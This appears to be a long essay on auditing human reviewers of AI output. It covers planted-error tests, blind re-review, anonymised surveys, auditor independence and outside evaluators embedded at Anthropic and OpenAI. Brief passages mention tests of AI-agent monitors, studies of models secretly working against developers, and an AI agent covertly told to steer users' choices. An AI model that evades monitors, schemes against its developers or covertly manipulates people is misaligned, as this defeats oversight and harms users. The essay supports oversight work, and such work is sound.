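| Faulty cases planted | If reviewers catch 80% of them, the true rate is plausibly | If reviewers catch 20% of them, the true rate is plausibly |
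|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38% to 96% | 4% to 62% |
| 10 | 49% to 94% | 6% to 51% |
| 40 | 65% to 90% | 10% to 35% |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 13% to 29% |

These two offices differ so much that five cases are usually enough to tell them apart. An auditor who took three or more catches as the sign of a free office would be right more than nine times in ten. More often, though, he will be looking for a smaller difference, such as whether a new target has lowered the catch rate from 80% to 60%. With 40 cases before the target and 40 after, he would expect 32 catches and then 24, which would fit a true drop of anything from nothing to about 40 percentage points. He would need roughly 80 cases in each period for a four-in-five chance of detecting the change.

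The sums also hold only if the planted cases are independent. If five caseworkers review eight cases each, one having a bad week may miss most of hers. Statisticians correct for such clustering by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of cases per person and r measures how alike one person's results are. With eight cases each and an r of 0.2, the divisor is 2.4, so 40 cases provide about as much evidence as 17 independent ones. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) reports that a planted-defect result in AI code review no longer held after a correction for clustering.

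The auditor should plant sound cases too, because a caseworker who rejected everything would catch all 40 faults. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out four outcomes for the same reason: an officer can be right or wrong about either a dangerous bag or a harmless one. With results for both kinds of case, the auditor can calculate the likelihood ratio directly.

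A poor result doesn't show why reviewers missed the planted errors. Someone may be hurrying them, they may be misreading the system's score, or the auditor may have made the errors too obscure. To test for pressure, the auditor can plant similar cases in ordinary weeks and in weeks with a deadline. If the same reviewers catch 32 of 40 errors in ordinary weeks and 8 of 40 in deadline weeks, poor training can hardly explain the drop.

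### Fictional guns at real airports

Airports have used planted cases on a large scale. Software called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, records whether the officer spots it, and gives feedback. Many countries require it. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening. US regulators use similar methods, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. US regulators also require clinical laboratories to process samples whose results only the regulator knows.

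Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that officers at one European airport caught 88% of the projected items. Earlier studies had reported about 80% and 90%. These rates are impressive for decisions that take seconds, but the officers have one well-defined task, constant practice and quick feedback. Few people who review AI output can expect those conditions.

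The 88% may also overstate the officers' skill. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers to rate 600 of the images, and 34% had a visible artefact or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These flaws appeared in 65% of the images where the software had projected the item onto loose belongings in a tray, compared with 8% of those where it had used a bag. If officers caught all the unrealistic images, they must have caught about 82% of the realistic ones to reach 88% overall. That is still a good score, but officers might also learn to look for artefacts instead of weapons. The same could happen in the housing office if all the auditor's invented tenants have unusually tidy bank statements.

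Planting images also changes the work. People who search for something very rare become less inclined to report it and so miss more of it. The software keeps officers alert by making "threats" more common. This is good for safety, but it means the catch rate at an airport with planted images doesn't measure how well officers would do without them.

### Planted errors in AI-assisted work

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors review AI output. They gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors. *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, PcMED Project's summary of the study, reports that the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Each one got past at least 13 of the 20, and only one doctor corrected all four. According to epocrates, doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty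 drafts unedited. Yet 90% of the doctors considered the drafts trustworthy.

A catch rate of about one-third is closer to the rate in the invented pressured office than to the rate in the free one. But this was a simulation, and neither summary describes anyone threatening the doctors or setting them a target. Misplaced trust could account for the result, so an auditor who found the same rate in a clinic shouldn't assume that a manager was to blame. The study also used only four faulty drafts, so it is limited evidence of how doctors handle AI errors in general.

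Human review works in some settings. *For the record*, a review of research on automated clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. AI reviewers seem to have the same weakness. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so some of the high-scoring systems may just have flagged more problems. Still, an auditor who plants only wrong numbers and never removes a document will probably overestimate how much reviewers catch.

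Most recent AI tests that use planted cases have examined machines rather than people. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found 54 of 63 vulnerabilities planted in software, as Ghanem recounts. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had known about. Apollo Research has planted failures in records of AI agents' work to test the automated monitors that Anthropic and OpenAI use. According to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

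One proposal is to measure the share of planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. This is a sensible test of the whole process, but it could reveal very little about the humans. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50. If those 50 were chosen at random, a tester would have to plant about 2,000 flaws that the monitors flag for one to reach a person, on average. The company filters the flagged transcripts first, so the odds are presumably better, but testing the reviewers properly would also require putting flaws directly among the 50.

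Errors that an auditor invents may also be easier to catch than the ones an AI system makes. Ghanem offers a way to check this with a coincident-failure ratio:

ρ = P(escape) / [P(emit) × P(miss)]

P(emit) is the share of the system's outputs that are faulty, P(miss) is the share of independently planted faults that the reviewer misses, and P(escape) is the share of all outputs that are both faulty and approved. Suppose 5% of outputs are faulty and the caseworker misses 20% of planted faults. If the system's own faults were no harder for her to catch, 1% of all outputs would be faulty and approved. If the true figure is 2.5%, ρ is 2.5, and she misses half of the system's own faults. One possible reason is that she finds the system's wrong but fluent summaries more convincing than the faults the auditor invents. Ghanem has not measured ρ for any team, and an auditor could measure it only by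 finding out which approved outputs were faulty.

### A second reviewer who doesn't know the first answer

One way to test the review is blind re-review, in which a second person reviews a sample of real cases without seeing the AI's output or the first reviewer's decision. If she knew that a colleague had approved a case, she might look for reasons to agree. She also needs the original documents, enough time, and a different manager from the one who may have pressured the first team.

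If second reviewers as good as the free team re-examined 200 approvals from each office, they would reject about four from the free office and about 29 from the pressured one. Part of that gap exists because the pressured office received worse material, so the auditor should also sample rejections. The auditor can then calculate how often the first team had also rejected the items that the second reviewers reject. If the two teams' mistakes are independent, that rate would be about 66% in the free office and 20% in the pressured one.

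Even careful reviewers sometimes disagree. For *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three expert reviewers assessed the results of 280 runs of AI-assisted social science research without knowing which version of the process had produced each one. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.67, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two equally careful caseworkers each approved 95% of files and had the same kappa, the second would reject between one and two of every hundred files the first had approved. An auditor should therefore worry about a rate well above that, and ask a third person to settle the disputed cases before concluding that the first reviewer was wrong.

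Blind re-review has a great advantage over planting cases because the errors it finds are real, but it takes more time. At 15 minutes a case, re-reviewing 1,000 files would take 250 hours, while caseworkers would need ten hours to read 40 planted ones. The second reviewer can also miss an error because they lack the same knowledge as the first. If nobody in the housing office knows that a certain allowance doesn't count as income, two honest reviewers working independently will both wrongly decide to stop a tenant's benefit.

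### Recording a view before seeing the AI's

An office can also have the caseworker read the documents and record her own decision before the software shows its recommendation. Ghanem includes this among the conditions for effective review, and suggests tracking how many cases have this earlier decision on record and how often it differs from the recommendation.

Comparing the two entries shows whether a caseworker changed her decision after seeing the AI's recommendation. Suppose her first decision differs from the AI's in 120 of 1,000 files, but she keeps it in only ten. She may have switched in the other 110 because the system pointed out payments she had overlooked, or because she didn't want to fill in the rejection form. If a blind re-review of the 110 finds that the AI was right in 100, she was probably learning from it. If the AI was wrong in 60, she gave up a correct decision 60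 times, and the auditor has good reason to ask why.

Without the first entry, he can't separate the two. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option that their AI agent had been secretly told to favour. How much the agent influenced them depends on how often the same people would have chosen that option unaided.

The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which made people slow down, gives the practice some support. Ghanem treats the more specific claim, that reviewers share more of a machine's errors when they see its verdict first, as an untested hypothesis. In an office, a hurried caseworker could get around the method by typing "stop payment" in every first box because she knows the AI usually recommends it. The method also takes as long as doing the work without AI, which removes much of the reason for buying the system. Using it on a random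 tenth of files would take less time, provided the caseworker can't tell in advance which files are chosen and treat them differently.

### When people know that someone is watching

*Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (Srigley and colleagues, 2014) measured how much an observer can change the behavior of hospital staff. For eight months, an electronic system recorded every use of soap and hand rub in two units of a teaching hospital and tracked the auditors who came to observe. Staff used dispensers within an auditor's sight 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 times an hour for dispensers out of sight at the same times. The dispensers in sight had averaged 1.07 uses an hour in the previous week, and the increase began after the auditors arrived. Use did not change significantly inside patients' rooms, where auditors presumably saw less.

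Such a change in behaviour is usually called the "Hawthorne effect", and it can fade quickly. Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues found in *Out of sight, out of mind* that staff on two transplant wards in Toronto cleaned their hands about 2.5 times as often in the room nearest the auditor, but the effect did not last beyond the first hour after the auditor left. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports that human observers in a Brazilian intensive care unit recorded 64.7% compliance in one phase of the study, while an electronic system recorded 40.3% when no observer was present.

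An auditor who announces a week of testing in the housing office may therefore measure an unusually careful week. Keeping the test secret helps only for a while. In interviews for *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation*, hospital staff described nurses who recognised the auditors and warned their colleagues, and student auditors who went unrecognised for about a month. In the trial reported in *Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs*, researchers gave observers a cover story and limited each visit to 15 minutes, because earlier work suggested that staff began to react to observers after that time.

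Planted cases have an advantage over an observer in the corridor. If a caseworker can't recognise them, she can't save her best work for them, and any extra care she takes also benefits real tenants. The office could tell everyone that planting goes on all year, then insert one planted case in every hundred. The results would describe review under permanent testing, so they would reflect ordinary work if the testing is permanent. If it is a one-off, the auditor can check review times in the log. If they doubled when he arrived and fell back when he left, the catch rate from his visit is too high. Pistillo and colleagues also expect planted tests to overstate how much reviewers catch in ordinary work.

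### Cases that somebody wants approved

Even a perfect score on planted cases wouldn't show whether a reviewer can resist the most troubling kind of pressure, which comes from someone who wants a particular outcome. A caseworker who finds the error in an invented tenant's file, when nobody in particular cares about the outcome, might still approve a flawed file after her manager says he needs it approved by Friday. Similarly, the Boeing unit member who was under pressure to sign off on a non-compliant 737 MAX could have caught every planted defect in the factory and still have given in.

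A second proposal from Pistillo and colleagues comes closer to addressing this problem. They suggest planting flawed AI-generated proposals among the major decisions that companies reserve for people, such as whether to deploy a model, and counting how many the people reject. But it would be hard to make the pressure real. A chief executive who knows that the proposed release is a test has no reason to push for it, so the testers would have to deceive her about her own company's product and stop the release if the reviewer gives in.

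In the housing office, an auditor could ask the manager to send a planted case with an urgent note. The caseworker would face something like real pressure, but she would learn afterwards that her manager had helped to trick her. The next time he sent an urgent note, she might wonder whether it was another test, and she would have less reason to tell him or the auditor the truth about how the office works. Most auditors would probably do better to plant only ordinary files, and to report a score of 32 out of 40 as evidence that the caseworker pays attention rather than that she is free to refuse.

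## Asking reviewers about pressure, and keeping auditors free of it

An auditor can't use planted cases to find out whether a caseworker would reject a file that her manager wants approved. But the caseworker may know, or at least remember the last time she faced that choice, so it makes sense to ask her.

Suppose the auditor privately asks each of the housing office's five caseworkers, "Has your manager put you under pressure to approve cases?" One says yes, and the auditor reports that a member of staff has complained. The manager has only five people to suspect and remembers whom he spoke to. If all five had said no, nobody would have been in trouble. Caseworkers therefore have a reason to answer no even when the truth is yes, so the interview puts them under the kind of pressure the auditor is trying to measure.

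The wording makes this worse. To say yes, she has to accuse her manager and decide that what he did counts as pressure, when she may see the five o'clock deadline as part of the job.

### Asking about the last case

The auditor will probably learn more by asking about events. He could start by asking the reviewer about the last case she wanted to reject. The question implies that wanting to reject a case is normal, so she can answer without admitting fault. Asking for the last case, rather than the worst, makes it harder for her to pick a story that proves a point. If he asks thirty reviewers, he can count how many of their cases ended in a rejection. A caseworker who can't remember wanting to reject any of 600 files may have an unusually good AI system, or she may have stopped looking for problems.

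Then the auditor asks the reviewer what happened next. She might say that a tenant's "undeclared income" looked like a refund, but it was the last week of the month and she didn't pursue it. Without accusing anyone, she has told him about a deadline and her doubt, and given him a file to check. He should request that file in a batch of fifty, because if he asked for it alone, the manager could work out who had talked.

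The auditor can also ask the reviewer who would have heard about it if she had rejected the case. The log can't show this, because it has no entry for a rejection that never happened. If she says that her manager gets an email about every rejection, the auditor can have someone reject a planted case and check whether an email goes out.

People admit more readily to pressure they resisted than to pressure they gave in to. One Boeing employee, for example, told the FAA about pressure they had resisted. An auditor can ask a caseworker what a new colleague would do with the same file, which lets her describe the usual practice without describing her own conduct. She may pass on gossip, so the auditor should also ask whether she has seen what she describes.

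The interview arrangements matter as much as the wording of the questions. If he interviews only two of the five caseworkers, any criticism in his report will point to one of those two as the source. He should interview all five for about the same length of time and choose the order himself.

### People who have left

A former caseworker can't lose shifts for talking to an auditor. She may also know how a dispute ended, while a current caseworker may still be in the middle of one. The auditor should get former caseworkers' names from payroll rather than from the manager, who might leave out the people with the most to say.

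Former staff aren't entirely free to talk, since they may need a reference or have signed a confidentiality agreement. If pressure drove people out, those who left will also describe a worse office than most of their colleagues experienced, and someone the manager dismissed may want revenge.

Details help the auditor judge what leavers say. If four people who never worked there at the same time each describe the manager reversing a rejection before the payment run, a shared grudge is an unlikely explanation, and the auditor can look for the reversals in the payment system. Dates also help, because leavers may describe pressure that current staff deny, either out of fear or because the practice stopped when a new manager arrived. People who have moved to another team in the same organisation are a useful middle group, because they have a different manager but still know how the office works.

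### Accountants who sign for work they skipped

For decades, accountants have surveyed their own profession about false records of checking. An audit team works through a list of steps, such as matching a sample of a company's invoices to deliveries, and someone signs for each step. The audit firm budgets a set number of hours for the job. "Premature sign-off" means signing for a step without completing it.

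Arnold, Bernardi and colleagues trace this research to a 1978 study by Rhode and cite two later ones. In a 1991 study by Raghunathan, about 58% of auditors admitted to having signed off prematurely at some point in their careers. In a 1997 study by Reckers, Wheeler and Wong-On-Wing, 78% admitted to having done so at least once in the previous year. Arnold and colleagues suggest that the problem may have been getting worse.

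The 58% includes people who signed off prematurely only once. Raghunathan sent questionnaires to staff of the "Big Eight", the largest accounting firms of the time. According to the abstract of his *Premature Signing-Off of Audit Procedures*, 85% of the 409 respondents had never done this, or had done it rarely or very rarely. Together, the two figures imply that about 42% had never done it, 43% had done it rarely or very rarely, and 15% more often. An auditor who asks caseworkers whether they have "ever" confirmed a file unread should expect a high number that is hard to interpret.

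Respondents most often said they had thought the step wasn't essential or had run short of time. Senior staff seemed the most likely to sign early, and they usually said the risk was low. Some of these people were using their judgement rather than giving in to pressure, and the accounts may have been fine, but each signature still recorded work that nobody had done.

The surveys differ so much that comparing their rates is risky. Bernardi and Arnold's table of earlier work lists samples ranging from 73 people to their own 494 managers and senior auditors, and at least two of the studies used students. Some researchers asked only about sign-off, while others considered it together with under-reporting of hours. So the rise from 58% to 78% could reflect different people and questions rather than a change in the profession.

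Under-reported hours can hide pressure on reviewers even when the work is done properly. An accountant who needs 50 hours for work with a 40-hour budget may skip some steps and sign them off as done, or she may finish them in her own time and log 40 hours. In the second case she has checked the accounts properly, but the firm concludes that 40 hours was enough and gives next year's team the same budget. Similarly, when a caseworker reads files at home before opening them on screen, her office underestimates how long her reviews take.

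The problem also exists outside the United States. In *A survey of time budget pressure and irregular auditing practices*, Willett and Page surveyed by post people who had just passed the final exams of the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, and found an "appreciable incidence" of irregular practices. Surveying recent graduates by post gives them some distance from their employers, which probably helps them answer candidly. Jais, Nawawi and Salin (2016) chose to study premature sign-off because it comes up so often, particularly in small and medium-sized firms, and cite research linking such behaviour to tight budgets and shrinking resources.

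Nehme, Michael and Haslam (2022), in *The Impact of Time Budget and Time Deadline Pressures on Audit Behaviour*, surveyed staff at all levels of Britain's four largest audit firms. They treat a shortage of budgeted hours and a deadline as separate pressures. That distinction would be useful in the housing office, where extra staff would fix the shortage of hours but might not relieve the pressure from a manager who wants the queue empty by five.

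The 78% figure is nearly thirty years old, and firms have since moved most of their working papers onto computers, so it can't be taken as a current rate. It also depends on people admitting to misconduct in a questionnaire, so if some were afraid to, the true rate in that sample was higher.

### Answers that can't be traced to a person

A survey can protect people by making each answer unreliable while keeping the total informative. The idea goes back to randomised response, a method Stanley Warner proposed in 1965. In one common version, each caseworker privately tosses a coin, and the auditor then asks whether she has approved a file this month that she thought was wrong. If the coin lands heads, she says "yes" whatever the truth is, and if it lands tails, she answers honestly. Nobody can tell whether a given "yes" is an admission, but if 65% of a large group say "yes", the auditor can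 work out that about 30% have approved such a file.

This relies on people following odd instructions. A caseworker who has never approved a bad file may refuse to say she has, even when the coin flip requires it, because saying so feels like a false confession. The estimate is then too low.

A list experiment does not need the coin. The auditor gives half the reviewers four harmless statements, such as "I worked through lunch this week", and asks only how many are true. The other half get the same four plus "I approved a file this month that I thought was wrong". If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.2, the difference of 0.3 means that about 30% of reviewers have approved such a file. A reviewer for whom all five statements are true still reveals her approval by answering "five", so the harmless statements must rarely all apply to the same person.

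"Hard garbling" leaves the randomising to software. The reviewer simply answers the question, and the software records a known share of "no" answers as "yes". Let p be the share of people who answer "yes", g the share of "no" answers that the software changes, and y the share it records as "yes". The recorded share contains everyone who said "yes", plus a fraction g of everyone who said "no":

y = p + g × (1 − p)

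Multiplying out and moving g to the left gives y − g = p × (1 − g), so

p = (y − g) / (1 − g)

If g is 20% and the software recorded 44% of answers as "yes", then p = (0.44 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.24 / 0.80, or 30%. This is the true rate if everyone answered honestly.

The coin toss gives the same formula with g at 50%. The two methods differ in who does the randomising, and when the software does it, a reviewer has to trust it not to keep her original answer.

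The protection is also weaker than it may seem. In this example, 30 of every 44 people with a recorded "yes" really said "yes", so a manager who assumed that everyone on the list had complained would be right about 68% of the time. If he punished them all, a caseworker who complained would certainly be punished, compared with a one-in-five chance if she kept quiet. The method protects her only if he is reluctant to punish people who may not have complained. A higher g would give him more reason to hesitate, but the auditor would need more respondents.

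### What the protection costs

The extra noise has a price. Compared with a direct question, hard garbling multiplies the number of people the auditor needs for the same precision by

y / [p × (1 − g)]

With the numbers above, the multiplier is 0.44 / 0.24, or about 1.8. If only 5% of people would answer "yes", y is 24% and the multiplier rises to 6, because a rarer problem produces fewer real "yes" answers relative to the false ones.

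The table gives the approximate number of respondents needed to estimate a true rate of 30% to within five percentage points, using a 95% interval. The number for the list experiment holds if each of the four harmless statements is true of half the reviewers, independently of the others.

| Method | Respondents needed |
|---|---|
| Direct question | 320 |
| Hard garbling, g = 20% | 590 |
| Coin toss | 1,400 |
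| List experiment | 6,800 |

If frightened reviewers answer "no" when asked directly whether they have been pressured, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of how many are willing to say "yes".

Few organisations have 590 reviewers. With 50 reviewers, a recorded share of 44% would mean 22 people, and the true rate could plausibly be from 13% to 47%. That might be enough to show that pressure exists, but not whether it fell after a change of manager. With five reviewers, the method is useless, and the auditor has to pool several offices or rely on interviews and former staff.

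Having the software change exactly one "no" in five, rather than giving each a one-in-five chance, might reduce the noise, but it could also reveal that somebody had complained. If nobody in a team of ten complained, the list would contain exactly two "yes" answers, so a manager who saw three would know that somebody had.

### The garment workers

The survey by Boudreau, Chassang, González-Torres and Heath at a Bangladeshi garment manufacturer tested hard garbling on people with real reasons to be afraid. VoxDev, which published the researchers' own summary, explains that the firm's senior managers wanted to know how much harassment there was. The researchers asked 2,245 workers about their direct supervisors, and assigned them at random to direct questions or to hard garbling. Applying the increases that Boudreau and colleagues report to the rates under direct questions gives these estimates:

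| Behaviour | Direct question | Hard garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 5.9% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 6.7% |
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 14.4% |

The proportional increase is smallest for threatening behaviour, which workers were most willing to report openly. Pressure on a reviewer is perhaps closer to threats than to assault, so an auditor shouldn't assume that direct questions miss three-quarters of it. But unlike the garment workers, a reviewer who says she gave in is also admitting a fault of her own.

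Boudreau and colleagues also tried to win trust in two gentler ways, by having interviewers build rapport with some workers and by not asking others for details that would identify their team. Neither raised reporting. This is a warning for auditors who rely on a friendly manner and a promise of confidentiality, although a phone call leaves little time to build trust and a longer relationship might do better.

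Garbled answers can also show more than a single rate. In slides presented in 2024, Boudreau and colleagues ask what share of employees is responsible for the damage and how isolated victims are across teams. An auditor could similarly ask whether one manager accounts for most of the pressure or whether it exists in every team. In the first case, moving that manager might help. The second would suggest that a target or a shortage of staff is the cause.

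### An auditor who needs the client

This work is wasted if the auditor leaves the answers out of his report. He is a reviewer too, and he may lose the next contract if he refuses to approve a client's process.

The *International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* covers part of this problem under the term "intimidation threat", which exists when actual or perceived pressure, including attempts at undue influence, may deter an accountant from acting objectively. A client might threaten to dismiss the firm over a disagreement, or the accountant's boss might tell her she won't be promoted unless she accepts the client's improper accounting treatment. Dependence on the client's fees is a separate "self-interest threat", but a client who pays the auditor and can replace him creates both threats.

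The word "perceived" means that an accountant can't ignore the threat merely because the client may not have meant it. She must consider whether a reasonable and informed outsider would find the threat acceptable. If not, she must remove its cause, apply safeguards, or decline or end the work. The weakness is that she decides for herself whether she must give up the work, even though she would lose by doing so.

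### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when the client loses that power. Industrial plants there chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan changed this for 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and left the other 240 under the old system. They published their results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

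The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the 233 plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover proper measurement and a modest profit. Independent agencies then repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also received a bonus for accurate reports.

According to 3ie (2019), which funds and publishes evaluations of development programmes, auditors under the old system systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. 3ie says false reports of compliance fell by 80% under the new system. The plants also polluted less, presumably because they could no longer count on being reported as compliant.

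A regulator could have suspected the auditors from the pile-up just below the limit, without talking to any of them, because honest readings would be spread on both sides. If AI developers or housing offices had to show that reviewers catch, say, 75% of planted errors, a run of audit reports at 76% and 77% should raise the same suspicion.

The experiment doesn't show which change mattered most, because the same plants got random assignment, central payment and re-checks together. The method may also work a little less well for human review. An inspector can measure a chimney again and compare two numbers, but a second auditor may honestly disagree with the first about whether a caseworker was free to refuse. Still, a council could copy most of the design. It could pick an auditor at random from a list, pay the auditor from a fund that the housing office doesn't control, and have another auditor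 repeat a tenth of the interviews and blind re-reviews.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

The AI companies haven't gone that far. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same at his. Both companies later signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a promise to work with external auditors or evaluators.

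Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access much like an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may publicly object to these. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish.

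Money is a smaller worry here than it was in Gujarat. Under Anthropic's policy, evaluators shouldn't hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. METR could survive losing any one company's goodwill. It relies on donations and takes no compensation for this work, according to its *Featured Research* page, though companies give it access to their models and tokens, the units in which they measure use. In August, METR said in its *Updates* that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

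METR does, however, need companies to give it access. Anthropic chose METR, and since the arrangement is voluntary, Anthropic can presumably end it. A nonprofit whose purpose is to examine the most advanced models may fear losing access as much as an accounting firm fears losing a fee. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the parallel is imperfect. The most important difference is surely that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

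| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | Anthropic |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | METR's donors |
| Who can end the arrangement | The plant | The researchers | Anthropic or METR |
| Who re-checks the work | No random re-checks | Independent agencies, at random | No outsider with equal access |

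METR's published work so far gives some idea of how free of pressure it is. In September, before the embedding began, it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 without payment. METR (2026) discloses that it drafted a summary, that Anthropic could review and edit the text, and that METR signed off on the result.

Two reports of 5 November came from a separate review that Anthropic had arranged before the September pledge. METR spent about 11 weeks on this review, analysing internal data and interviewing employees, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, as the company had said. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and the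 company had taken a different view. METR probably wouldn't have published that if it couldn't disagree with Anthropic, but the disagreement is fairly mild and doesn't show what would happen if METR concluded that Anthropic should withdraw a profitable model.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk and list what it had to leave out. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help competitors speed up too. That concern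 is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement much as it would otherwise have relied on Anthropic's. A second evaluator with the same access could re-check a random sample of the evidence without publishing it.

### What OpenAI's employees may tell an evaluator

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour, and Goodfire will study the models' inner workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

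Mowshowitz welcomes the projects but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. They are brief pilots, the evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI says the agreements fulfill its commitments under the White House Accord, which may well be true, since those commitments are weaker than Altman's pledge.

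Apollo can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule is only an inconvenience for claims about a model, because Apollo can test the model. But if a safety tester says that her manager told her to stop raising objections, Apollo may have no way to verify this independently, and would then need OpenAI to confirm the accusation before publishing it.

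Employees may also be wary of saying such a thing. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom it suspected of leaking information about model designs to an outside safety researcher. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages. OpenAI said it had fired them for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. The three dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

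Outsiders can't tell who is right, and neither can an employee deciding what to tell an evaluator. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, but The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Wang worried "employees will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". A written rule that staff may speak to evaluators in private, with a list of the few subjects they must avoid, would help more than a general assurance. METR asked developers for private staff interviews on 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced its arrangement. Anthropic has told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, so they at least know which subjects to avoid.

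### Audits required by law

Illinois will require annual audits of AI developers from 2028, so developers there will no longer be able to avoid audits by not inviting auditors. But compulsory audits aren't necessarily independent. Gujarat's plants also had to have audits, and their auditors reported false readings while the plants chose and paid them. Illinois will have much the same problem if developers hire their own auditors and can replace them after a bad report.

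A regulator would also struggle to assign auditors at random while so few organisations can evaluate an advanced model. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. But even with only three or four qualified auditors, the state could collect a fee from developers, pay the auditors itself, and require a developer that wants to change auditors to explain why publicly.
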